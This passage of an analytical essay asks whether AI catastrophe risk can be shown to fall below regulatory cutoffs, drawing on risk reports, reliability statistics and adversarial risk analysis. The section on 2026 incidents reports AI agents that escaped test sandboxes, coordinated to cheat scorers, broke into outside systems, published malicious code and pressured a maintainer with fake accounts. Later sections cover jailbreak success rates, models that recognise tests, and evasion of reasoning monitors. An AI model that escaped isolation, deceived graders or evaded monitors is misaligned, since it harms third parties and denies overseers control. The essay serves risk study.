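| AI undermining an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible | Low |
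| Automated research advancing dangerously fast | Very low | Low |
| People with limited resources making known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Better-resourced groups making novel ones | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

The first category, which Anthropic called "sabotage" in February and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August, is the closest to takeover. It covers, for example, an AI system that tampers with safety research or plants a weakness for a later model to exploit. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In an assessment between the two reports, Anthropic had already rated the risk as very low but higher than before.

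The rating for known weapons changed for a different reason. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and then decided that its February rating had been too low. The model had not changed, but the risk in February had been higher than Anthropic believed when it published the first report.

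According to Webull, Anthropic had less confidence than before in its rating for automated research because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. METR, which evaluates AI models, had already concluded in May that the report did not adequately support the "very low" rating from February (METR, 2026).

A regulator cannot compare a rating of "low" with a cutoff such as 10⁻⁶. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's ratings have no strict definitions. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic's argument calls for multiplying the chance that it occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent, but words like "unlikely" and "low" cannot be multiplied. If Anthropic gave numbers, outsiders could at least see which of the three the conclusion depends on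 most.

Even so, Anthropic chose in February to call two of these risks "not negligible", so it was not treating them as de minimis. Anthropic also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The prospectus is weaker evidence than the risk reports, since companies list remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. But it would be awkward for a company to warn its investors of a risk and then ask a regulator to ignore it.

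Some of the company's staff give much higher figures for the future. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, or about 1% per year. That is around 15 times the yearly rate implied by the expert panel's forecast for 2030, and extinction is a much worse outcome than the one the panel considered. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Axios there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Others have since repeated this as a 25% chance of extinction, which is more specific than what he said.

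Hubinger's 10% is consistent with a "low" rating because Anthropic's reports assess its current models, while Hubinger is estimating the risk from the far more powerful ones that may follow. Together, the two assessments suggest that the people building these systems expect the risk to rise steeply.

### When might the benefits be worth the risk?

A risk above a cutoff can still be acceptable. People accept risks far greater than one in a million when they drive cars or undergo surgery, because they get something in return. The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asking how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth.

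A simplified version shows what the answer depends on. Let U₀ be the value of people's lives without advanced AI and U₁ their value if AI goes well, and count extinction as zero. Taking a risk p is worthwhile if (1 − p) × U₁ is greater than U₀, which means

p < 1 − U₀/U₁.

Suppose a year of life is worth six times what a person now spends in a year, and AI makes people 45 times richer, as 10% growth for 40 years would. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the value of a year rises from 6 to about 9.8, and people should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 39%. But extra money may lose its value faster. Under another common assumption, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year only from 6 to 7, and the most they should accept is 14%. In Jones's fuller model, too, the acceptable risk is high if people keep benefiting from more wealth and much lower if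 they soon have enough.

Longer lives change the result, because extra years of healthy life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made AI risk widely known, emphasizes this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years, and the same formula would justify a 97% risk of death.

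A result that extreme is a good reason to examine the formula's assumptions. The formula treats the benefits as certain once catastrophe is avoided. If there is only a 10% chance that AI makes people 45 times richer, and otherwise it changes nothing, the acceptable risk in the first example falls from 39% to about 6%. The formula also leaves out everyone not yet born. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) recalls that Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If they are counted, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. Bostrom's newer argument deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist.

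The choice is also usually about when to build AI, rather than whether to build it at all. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so a one-year delay would take away those people's chance of a much longer life. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the delay must lower it to about 9.3% or less to be worthwhile, on average, for people alive today. The argument for haste therefore depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom himself often favours building the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

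The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction at which he would still let AI development continue. He sets his at 2%, reasoning that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save people from them. As a rough check, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 5% chance of one caused by AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. On this measure alone, AI would have to prevent nearly all the other catastrophes to offset its own risk.

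### Who may accept the risk?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks these calculations leave out consent. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Nearly any passenger would refuse. The driver at least asks, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

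Häggström would accept a 10⁻³⁰ chance of catastrophe, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. At one in a million, releasing a single model would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he takes very seriously. He would not call the release wrong on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses leads to the same trouble as Pascal's mugging. He objects to the companies because he believes the present risk is much higher, well over 10%.

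He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each model separately, because with a 2% risk per release, humanity's chance of survival falls below one half after 35 releases.

Consent is harder to put into practice than the taxi example suggests. A patient can refuse medical treatment, but if every person on Earth could veto a technology, nobody could build anything that affects many people. Häggström accepts that such a veto would have stopped much of the progress that made people richer. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That is a reasonable standard for a national government, but it is less clear how voters in one country could consent on behalf of people in another, who would share the risk.

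Companies now mostly weigh the risks and benefits themselves. Anthropic wrote in February that its continued development of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as informing the world about AI and showing that safety practices are practical. Such benefits are real if another company would otherwise build the same systems less carefully. But every leading developer can make that argument about its competitors, and Anthropic profits if its development passes the test. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a public statement in November objecting that the company warns of AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first".

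Outside review has begun, but under limits set by the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or prevented its publication, but did neither. To decide whether to accept a risk of this size, the public would need reviewers who can see the underlying evidence and whose findings the company cannot redact or block.

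## What a short record without catastrophe can show

In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, no AI system has taken over and nobody has used one to kill on a large scale. A sceptic can reasonably cite this as evidence that the risk is low. It is also the only direct evidence of how often such catastrophes happen, and statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much such a record can show.

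### The rule of three

Suppose catastrophes happen independently of one another at an average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then

e^(−rn).

A high rate would make a clean record surprising. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would give the record less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate they cannot reject:

r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

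The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the yearly rate of catastrophe by dividing three by the number of years without one. For four years, the bound is 0.75 per year. The record alone therefore cannot rule out a rate of three catastrophes every four years, though the actual risk is surely much lower. Bringing the bound down to 10⁻⁶ per year, the cutoff for older American reactors, would take about three million years without a catastrophe.

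Engineers can shorten the wait by watching many machines at once, since 1,000 reactors running for a year give 1,000 reactor-years. This helps less with AI, where the cutoff has to cover all frontier models together. Twenty models in use for four years give 80 model-years, which lowers the bound for each model to 0.0375 per year. But the bound for all twenty together is still 20 × 0.0375, or 0.75 per year.

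Even the 400-year record without an extreme solar flare gives an upper bound on the rate of such flares of only 0.0075 per year. Engineers could screen out flares because they also had a model of the reactor.

### Why testing cannot prove very low rates

Software engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that aircraft or train software would fail less often than, say, once in a billion hours. They found that if all you know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of failing within the next t hours. Getting even odds of a billion more hours without failure therefore takes a billion hours of flawless testing, which is about 114,000 years, or 114 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

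Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those that rarely cause one stay hidden. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In one military-style command and control system, the average running time between failures was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing and 1,054 units after 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable.

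Very reliable software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers who built a program this reliable would not know it was until it had been in use for a very long time.

Regulators of the period accepted this. British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues cite as a model for AI, did not cover software faults, because aviation authorities had no method they trusted to measure them. But Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that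 doing so is always practical.

### What a strong prior can add

If testing can't supply the evidence, prior belief has to. Bayesian statistics combines what someone believed beforehand, called the prior, with what they then observed. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the prior counts as b imaginary years without a failure. After t real years without one, the estimated yearly rate is

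1 / (b + t).

Someone with no prior belief sets b to zero and, after four years without a catastrophe, estimates a probability of 1/4 per year. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ per year requires a b of 999,996. That estimate would come almost entirely from the prior, since the record contributes only four of the million years.

The record can still settle some disagreements. Suppose someone in 2022 thought a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁶ per year and some much higher rate were equally likely.

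| Higher rate per year | Chance of four quiet years at that rate | Probability of the higher rate now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 49% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 49.9% |

After four years without a catastrophe, anyone who expected one every year was almost certainly wrong. But those years are very weak evidence against a rate of 1% per year, which is roughly what Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk implies, and even weaker evidence against the expert panel's forecast of 0.07% per year.

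A strong prior needs a basis. Bridge builders get one by loading a bridge more heavily than traffic ever will, but software has no equivalent of a heavier load because it fails on odd combinations of inputs. A developer might point to its track record instead. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all we know about a method is that it has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty safe models, there is still a one in 22 chance that the next one is not safe enough. This estimate is generous because it assumes that someone has already shown the first twenty to be safe enough.

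The best available basis for a strong prior that AI catastrophe is improbable has been the inability argument, which holds that models lack the abilities needed to cause one. As models gain those abilities, a strong prior needs a different basis.

### A record of different machines

The calculations so far assume that the system being observed stays the same. A reactor stays roughly the same for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by mid-August Anthropic had built two successors to Claude Mythos 5, and its staff were using the stronger one heavily.

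The abilities of AI models also change. According to SiliconANGLE, Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in April 2026, was the first model that could find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically. The years before April therefore show little about what happens when models have that skill. If we count only the eight months since, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 4.5 catastrophes per year, which is too high to be useful.

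A clean record has two possible explanations. The models may have been safe, or they may have been too weak to do much damage. Either would explain the past four years without catastrophe, but the risk over the next four depends heavily on which is true. Littlewood and Strigini recommend changing a trusted design as little as possible between versions, so that its record still applies to the new version. AI companies instead compete to make large changes from one version to the next.

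### Don't billions of uses count?

Someone might object that the sample should be measured by the number of people who use AI, which is more than a billion, rather than by four years of use, and that a sample that large should reveal even very rare dangers.

Suppose people hold a billion conversations with AI systems every day, or 365 billion a year. A year without catastrophe then gives an upper bound of about 8 × 10⁻¹² on the probability of catastrophe per conversation. Multiplying that by the number of conversations in a year gives an upper bound of three catastrophes per year. The rule of three gives the same bound when applied directly to one year, because the number of conversations cancels out.

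The large sample is good evidence about harms that one ordinary conversation can cause and that somebody would notice, such as dangerous medical advice. Developers can measure those failures even when they happen once in ten million conversations. For mass-casualty misuse, the relevant sample is the number of serious attempts by capable people. If ten such attempts had all failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%. For takeover, the relevant sample is the number of occasions on which a model could have gained lasting control. A billion requests for recipes and computer code may include no such occasions.

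Anthropic's searches of its own records show how much a failure rate depends on the sample. In July 2026 the company looked for cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' computers during hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six such runs among 141,006 in which the model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. In August the company found a seventh run among transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as serious, so the rate in the wider sample was seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because most of those transcripts came from situations where a break-in was never likely, so it does not show that the hacking tests were any safer.

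### Can survivors learn from surviving?

Extinction adds a further difficulty because it would leave nobody to record it. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, whatever the yearly risk of extinction has been. In Bayesian reasoning, an observation is evidence only if it is more probable on one hypothesis than on another, so some philosophers conclude that our survival so far is no evidence about the risk. They call this gap in our evidence the "anthropic shadow".

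The usual objection uses the example of a firing squad. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but it would still be absurd to conclude that the misses need no explanation. The prisoner should suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, because that would make survival far more likely. Similarly, suppose someone in 2022 thought the yearly extinction risk might be 50%. If it was, humanity had a one in 16 chance of lasting until now. That person can count our survival as evidence against the 50% figure, even though they could not have lived to count extinction as evidence for it.

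I'd side with the objection if anything hung on it, but very little does.

If it is right, four years of survival support a bound of 0.75 per year; otherwise they support no bound. The puzzle also doesn't arise for an engineered pandemic that kills a million people or a takeover that leaves people alive, because many people would be left to observe either one.

### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators estimate how likely meltdowns are by studying precursors, incidents that could have led to a meltdown if more had gone wrong. For example, if a reactor loses outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start, engineers can calculate the chance that the other would have failed as well.

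Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce ten incidents, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of going on to damage the core. The estimated frequency of core damage is then

10 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

Without the near misses, 1,000 reactor-years with no core damage would show only that the rate was below about 3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. Using the near misses to improve on that limit requires knowing how a reactor works, because otherwise nobody could calculate the one in 1,000.

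### The incidents of 2026

Several possible precursors to an AI catastrophe occurred in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to cheat on the test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before the company began shutting down the test runs on 19 July.

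This prompted Anthropic to search, and it eventually found four incidents. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar case in its July tests, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in the tests.

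These incidents weaken some of the arguments for disregarding the risk of AI takeover. In February, the International AI Safety Report argued that AI could not yet cause loss of control, partly because AI had limited ability to escape supervision and reach outside systems. By July, agents had done both for days at a time, though they were running with fewer safeguards than the companies' public products.

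These incidents are much weaker evidence that takeover is close. Nobody died in any of them, and the agents were trying to pass their tests, which is very different from seeking lasting control over people. Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and Wijk and colleagues found disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but the agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer.

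A nuclear analyst would ask how likely each incident was to end in catastrophe, but nobody can calculate that for AI. We can only calculate how low the chance must have been for the incidents together to contribute less than 10⁻⁶ per year to the risk. Counting OpenAI's case, Anthropic's four and the British one, there were six incidents in 2026, so each must have had, on average, less than a one in six million chance of leading to catastrophe. That may well be true of the models involved, if they were too weak to take over no matter what they tried. But it would be rash to assume it of a much stronger model that behaved the same way.

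The cause of an incident also matters. In July, Anthropic called its cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. If so, disconnecting the tests from the internet would largely fix the problem. The company later withdrew that explanation. When its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The paper reports similar results with other companies' models. Such a tendency could cause trouble well outside hacking tests, and Anthropic raised its rating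 of the risk from misaligned models after the first incidents came to light.

In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is real progress, but models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and 30% is still far from the rates that matter for screening.

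Six is probably also an undercount. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents, and the two victims the company had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's AI rules. Nuclear operators have to report their near misses, so regulators can count them.

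Letting developers proceed and correct course later relies on people recognising warnings in time. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", but one of its teams had already seen, in late May, agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant what that team had seen was, and they allowed the hacking tests to resume. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

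## Whether adversaries who adapt can be given a probability

Counting past events may be a poor way to estimate the probability of mass-casualty misuse or AI takeover. Nuclear engineers can learn from near misses because pumps and backup generators keep failing in much the same ways. But mass-casualty misuse always involves a person who changes the plan when the defences change, and takeover would involve an AI system that might behave differently when somebody is checking on it.

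### Why attackers differ from earthquakes

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, contrast earthquakes and tornadoes, which strike at random, with attackers who study the defences first. Suppose a plant's gate is broken one day in ten, and an attack succeeds only on those days. An attacker who picks a day at random succeeds one time in ten, but one who watches the gate and waits for it to break succeeds every time. The chance of success therefore depends on whether the attacker watches and waits, which the plant's owner doesn't know.

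Attackers may also read the defender's risk assessment. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker might avoid the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. The middle attack then becomes the most likely. Another attacker might choose the top attack from the list, and the ranking would come true even if the experts had drawn it at random.

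Even a long record of attacks can point the wrong way. Brown and Cox invent one with two kinds of attack and two kinds of attacker:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier for both groups, and A has the higher success rate in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If this pushed everyone towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

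The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, reproduces an analysis which found that Americans were twice as likely to die in a natural disaster as to be killed by a terrorist. Terrorist killings in the United States and Canada would have had to rise 35-fold to reach one death per 100,000 people per year, the analysis's threshold for unacceptable risk. These figures are a good reason to ask whether governments overspend on counter-terrorism. But they reflect the weapons attackers had and the defences they faced, so they are little help in predicting what attackers would do with a tool that made much larger attacks feasible.

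### The dispute over the bioterrorism model

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Experts estimated the probability of each choice a terrorist might make, much as they would estimate the probability that each part of a reactor might fail. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the model and in 2008 told the department not to base decisions on it until its faults were corrected. Some were mathematical errors, but the more basic fault was that the model took the probability of each terrorist decision as an input when it should have been an output. Analysts should start from what the attacker wants and can do, then calculate which attack would best serve those aims and how that choice would change with the defences.

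In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five members of the review committee argue that, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts using the department's method would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its using planes. Multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. This is a little unfair to the method, since analysts are supposed to add up all the possible plots, and any single plot is improbable. But the total includes only plots that somebody thought of. The plotters also chose the target and the weapon to suit each other, so it is wrong to multiply the probabilities as if the choices were independent.

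Many such assessments multiply threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the harm it does). Cox had already objected, in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), that the three are correlated. In the example of the broken gate, if the attacker comes on every day that the gate is broken and on no other, the chance of an attack on any given day and the average vulnerability are both 10%. The formula then gives a 1% daily chance of a successful attack, but the true chance is 10%.

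Cox also objects that risks calculated this way for separate targets can't be added together, and that the scores don't show how best to spend a defence budget. Cox proposes that the defender work out the attacker's best response to each possible set of defences and choose the defences with that response in mind.

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the conventional method. They argued that every probability expresses what somebody currently knows, so giving one to a terrorist attack is not fundamentally different from giving one to a natural disaster. Brown and Cox accept this logic for one person deciding alone, but they give an example in which it leads to a bad decision.

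In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded, and the attacker picks whichever looks likelier to work. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts either toll to 200,000. The best choice depends on whether the attacker can find out in advance if B will work:

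| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker can't find out | Expected deaths if the attacker can |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who can find out whether B would fail switches to A when it would, which is 40% of the time. If the attacker can't find out, the probability of attack A is zero, even though the defender has the same information about A and B in both cases. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who can't tell which case applies choose the option with the smaller worst case, which here means protecting lightly against both attacks.

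None of these critics rejected probability. The Research Council said that probability theory suits the task, and Brown and Cox think analysts can model what an attacker might learn. The National Academies' later *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk down. An analyst can accept that framework without multiplying the three. The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all the recommendations from the 2008 review that were credible, substantiated and actionable.

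An analyst can assign a probability to an attack, but that probability depends on assumptions about what the attacker wants, can do and might discover. To screen out an attack as too improbable, a regulator would need to show that its probability stays below the cutoff for every plausible attacker, including one who has learned that the regulator no longer looks for that attack.

### Defending against a specified attacker

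American nuclear regulators describe the attackers that plants must defend against, called the design basis threat, and don't ask owners to estimate how often attacks will happen. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* for physical protection describes attackers who are well trained, willing to die, armed with automatic weapons and explosives, and helped by someone inside the plant. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, plants must defend against the design basis threat "with high assurance", and the Commission revises the description when threats change. Since the rule gives no frequency, an owner can't avoid the requirement by arguing that attacks are rare.

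Somebody still has to decide how strong the attackers should be. Under the rule, they are assumed to have land and water vehicles but no aircraft. The Commission considered threats from the air when it revised the rule after 2001, but it has said that airport and airline security are the best protection against them. A design basis threat therefore also has a cutoff, but the cutoff applies to the attacker's strength, and where it is set can depend on who is best placed to provide the defence.

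An AI regulator could do something similar for misuse. It might specify a team of trained biologists with a fixed budget and six months to work, and require a developer to show that the team could not get significant help from its model. The regulator could set this test without guessing how many such teams exist. Agreeing on how skilled the team should be would be hard, but intelligence agencies and biologists can at least discuss that with evidence.

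### Two courts on "remote and speculative" attacks

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Two American appeals courts have considered whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may leave terrorism out of those studies altogether.

The first ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), was about a proposed storage facility for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Commission had argued that an attack was too remote and speculative to study and that nobody could calculate its probability. The judges rejected both arguments. They found it hard to see how the Commission could call the threat remote while conducting a "top to bottom" security review to guard against it. They also said the Commission could study likely methods of attack,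 the facility's weaknesses and the resulting damage without calculating a probability.

The ruling required a study and left the outcome open. The Commission wrote a supplemental assessment, and the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the same court held that the Navy had to consider terrorism when redeveloping a site in San Diego and had done so adequately.

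The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in 2009, when New Jersey wanted the Commission to study an aircraft attack before renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence for twenty years. The judges held that the renewal had no "reasonably close causal relationship" with such an attack, which would require both a criminal act and the failure of every agency responsible for preventing it. The Commission does not control the airspace. The judges added that it had already studied severe accidents and concluded that sabotage would do no worse damage than those. Ten days later Bauser (2009), a lawyer for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, sent the decision to the judges handling the Yucca Mountain licence, because the Institute was disputing the treatment of terrorist attacks in that case.

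Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) criticises the Third Circuit for ignoring the purposes of the Act. The Ninth Circuit had put the burden of proof on the Commission to justify leaving terrorism out, while the Third Circuit put it on New Jersey to show that a more meaningful study was possible. The Third Circuit was following its own earlier decision in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (Environmental Law Reporter), which accepted that the risk assessment techniques of the time could not usefully measure the risk of sabotage.

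Neither court found that the probability of an attack was below a cutoff. The Third Circuit cited its earlier refusal to hold fertiliser makers responsible for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which might appeal to an AI developer. But a company that runs its own AI model can monitor requests and refuse dangerous ones, whereas a fertiliser maker can't watch what each customer does with the product. The argument from severe accidents doesn't easily apply to AI either, because reactor engineers had already studied in detail the kind of damage a saboteur might do, and AI developers have no comparable accident analysis.

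### What insurers can price

Insurers seem to be a counterexample, since the US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

Estimating what an attack would cost is easier than estimating how likely it is. An insurer can find out how many people work near a target and what the buildings are worth without knowing anything about terrorists' plans. Setting a premium also requires an estimate of the probability, but the insurer can raise the premium the next year if that estimate turns out to be too low. The government also carries part of the risk. Brown and Cox complain that the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act gives the owners of power lines and pipelines less reason to protect them, because it covers losses after an attack.

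Carpenter's exercise could help governments decide how much to spend on preventing an AI-assisted attack, but it would not show that the attack is improbable enough to ignore. An insurer can stay in business with a rough estimate of the probability, whereas screening out the risk requires good evidence that the probability is below about one in a million.

### A thousand attempts a year

Suppose people make n independent attempts each year to use AI to kill on a large scale, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is about np when np is small.

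To keep the total annual probability under 10⁻⁶, the chance p that any one attempt succeeds must be below about 10⁻⁹ if there are a thousand attempts a year, or 10⁻⁷ if there are ten. Nobody knows the number of attempts, n, and it would probably rise if would-be attackers believed that AI improved their chances.

The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure. Suppose p starts at 10⁻⁹ and rises by 0.5% of its value after each failed attempt. The chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is then about 3 × 10⁻⁵, thirty times the cutoff for older American reactors.

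Safeguards on AI models currently fail far more often than one time in a billion. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people tried to get 26 models past their safeguards. Of the 5.7 million messages they sent, 2.8% succeeded. The rate was 0.3% for the hardest model to break and 11.4% for the easiest. In Gray Swan's own tests, the safeguards of three recent models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind failed in 2.9% to 6.2% of attempts to get help with biological weapons, and in 1.4% to 5.7% of those involving chemical weapons.

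The average matters less than the extremes, because an attacker can choose the easiest model that is capable enough to help. An attacker can also keep trying. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a hundred messages would have a 94% chance of at least one success. The contest results suggest that the chances are far from independent. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, but only 26% of them ever succeeded, and those who succeeded averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up early, but skill clearly made a large difference, so an average success rate probably understates what a skilled attacker could do.

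Even after a safeguard fails, several more things must happen before an attack causes mass death. The model's answer may be wrong or add nothing to what the person already knew. The event tree in the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* includes choosing a target and an agent, producing and releasing the agent, detection, and the medical response. Most would-be attackers would probably fail at one of these stages even with good advice. Developers can also close accounts that send suspicious requests, which limits how often a person can try.

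Whether all this is enough depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If an attempt has a 2.8% chance of getting past the safeguards, and each of four further steps has a 1% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance per attempt is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A thousand attempts a year give a total of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the cutoff. If the model's help raised each of the four steps to 3%, the total would be about 2 × 10⁻⁵, well above it. Few experts would claim to know whether the figure for a given step is 1% or 3%.

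A developer can avoid these estimates only if its model can't help with any of the steps, which is the inability argument again.

### When the system under test may be the adversary

Unlike a reactor, an AI model may behave differently when an inspector is present. This matters most for takeover, where the model itself would be the adversary.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often recognises tests. According to the AI news site Transformer, it mentions the possibility of a test much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the reasoning it writes out before answering. Apollo Research, an outside group with early access to the model, concluded that this made its tests less useful. If a model behaves well in a test it recognises, testers can't easily tell whether it would behave the same way outside one.

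Developers also look for misbehaviour by monitoring the reasoning a model writes out. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who is "deeply worried" that such monitoring is becoming harder and says it has "no good substitute now".

Most of the evidence that Astra can evade these monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to, so the evidence gives little reason to think the model is hostile. But it weakens any estimate of takeover risk that relies on monitors to catch a hostile model.

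### Can testers put a limit on it?

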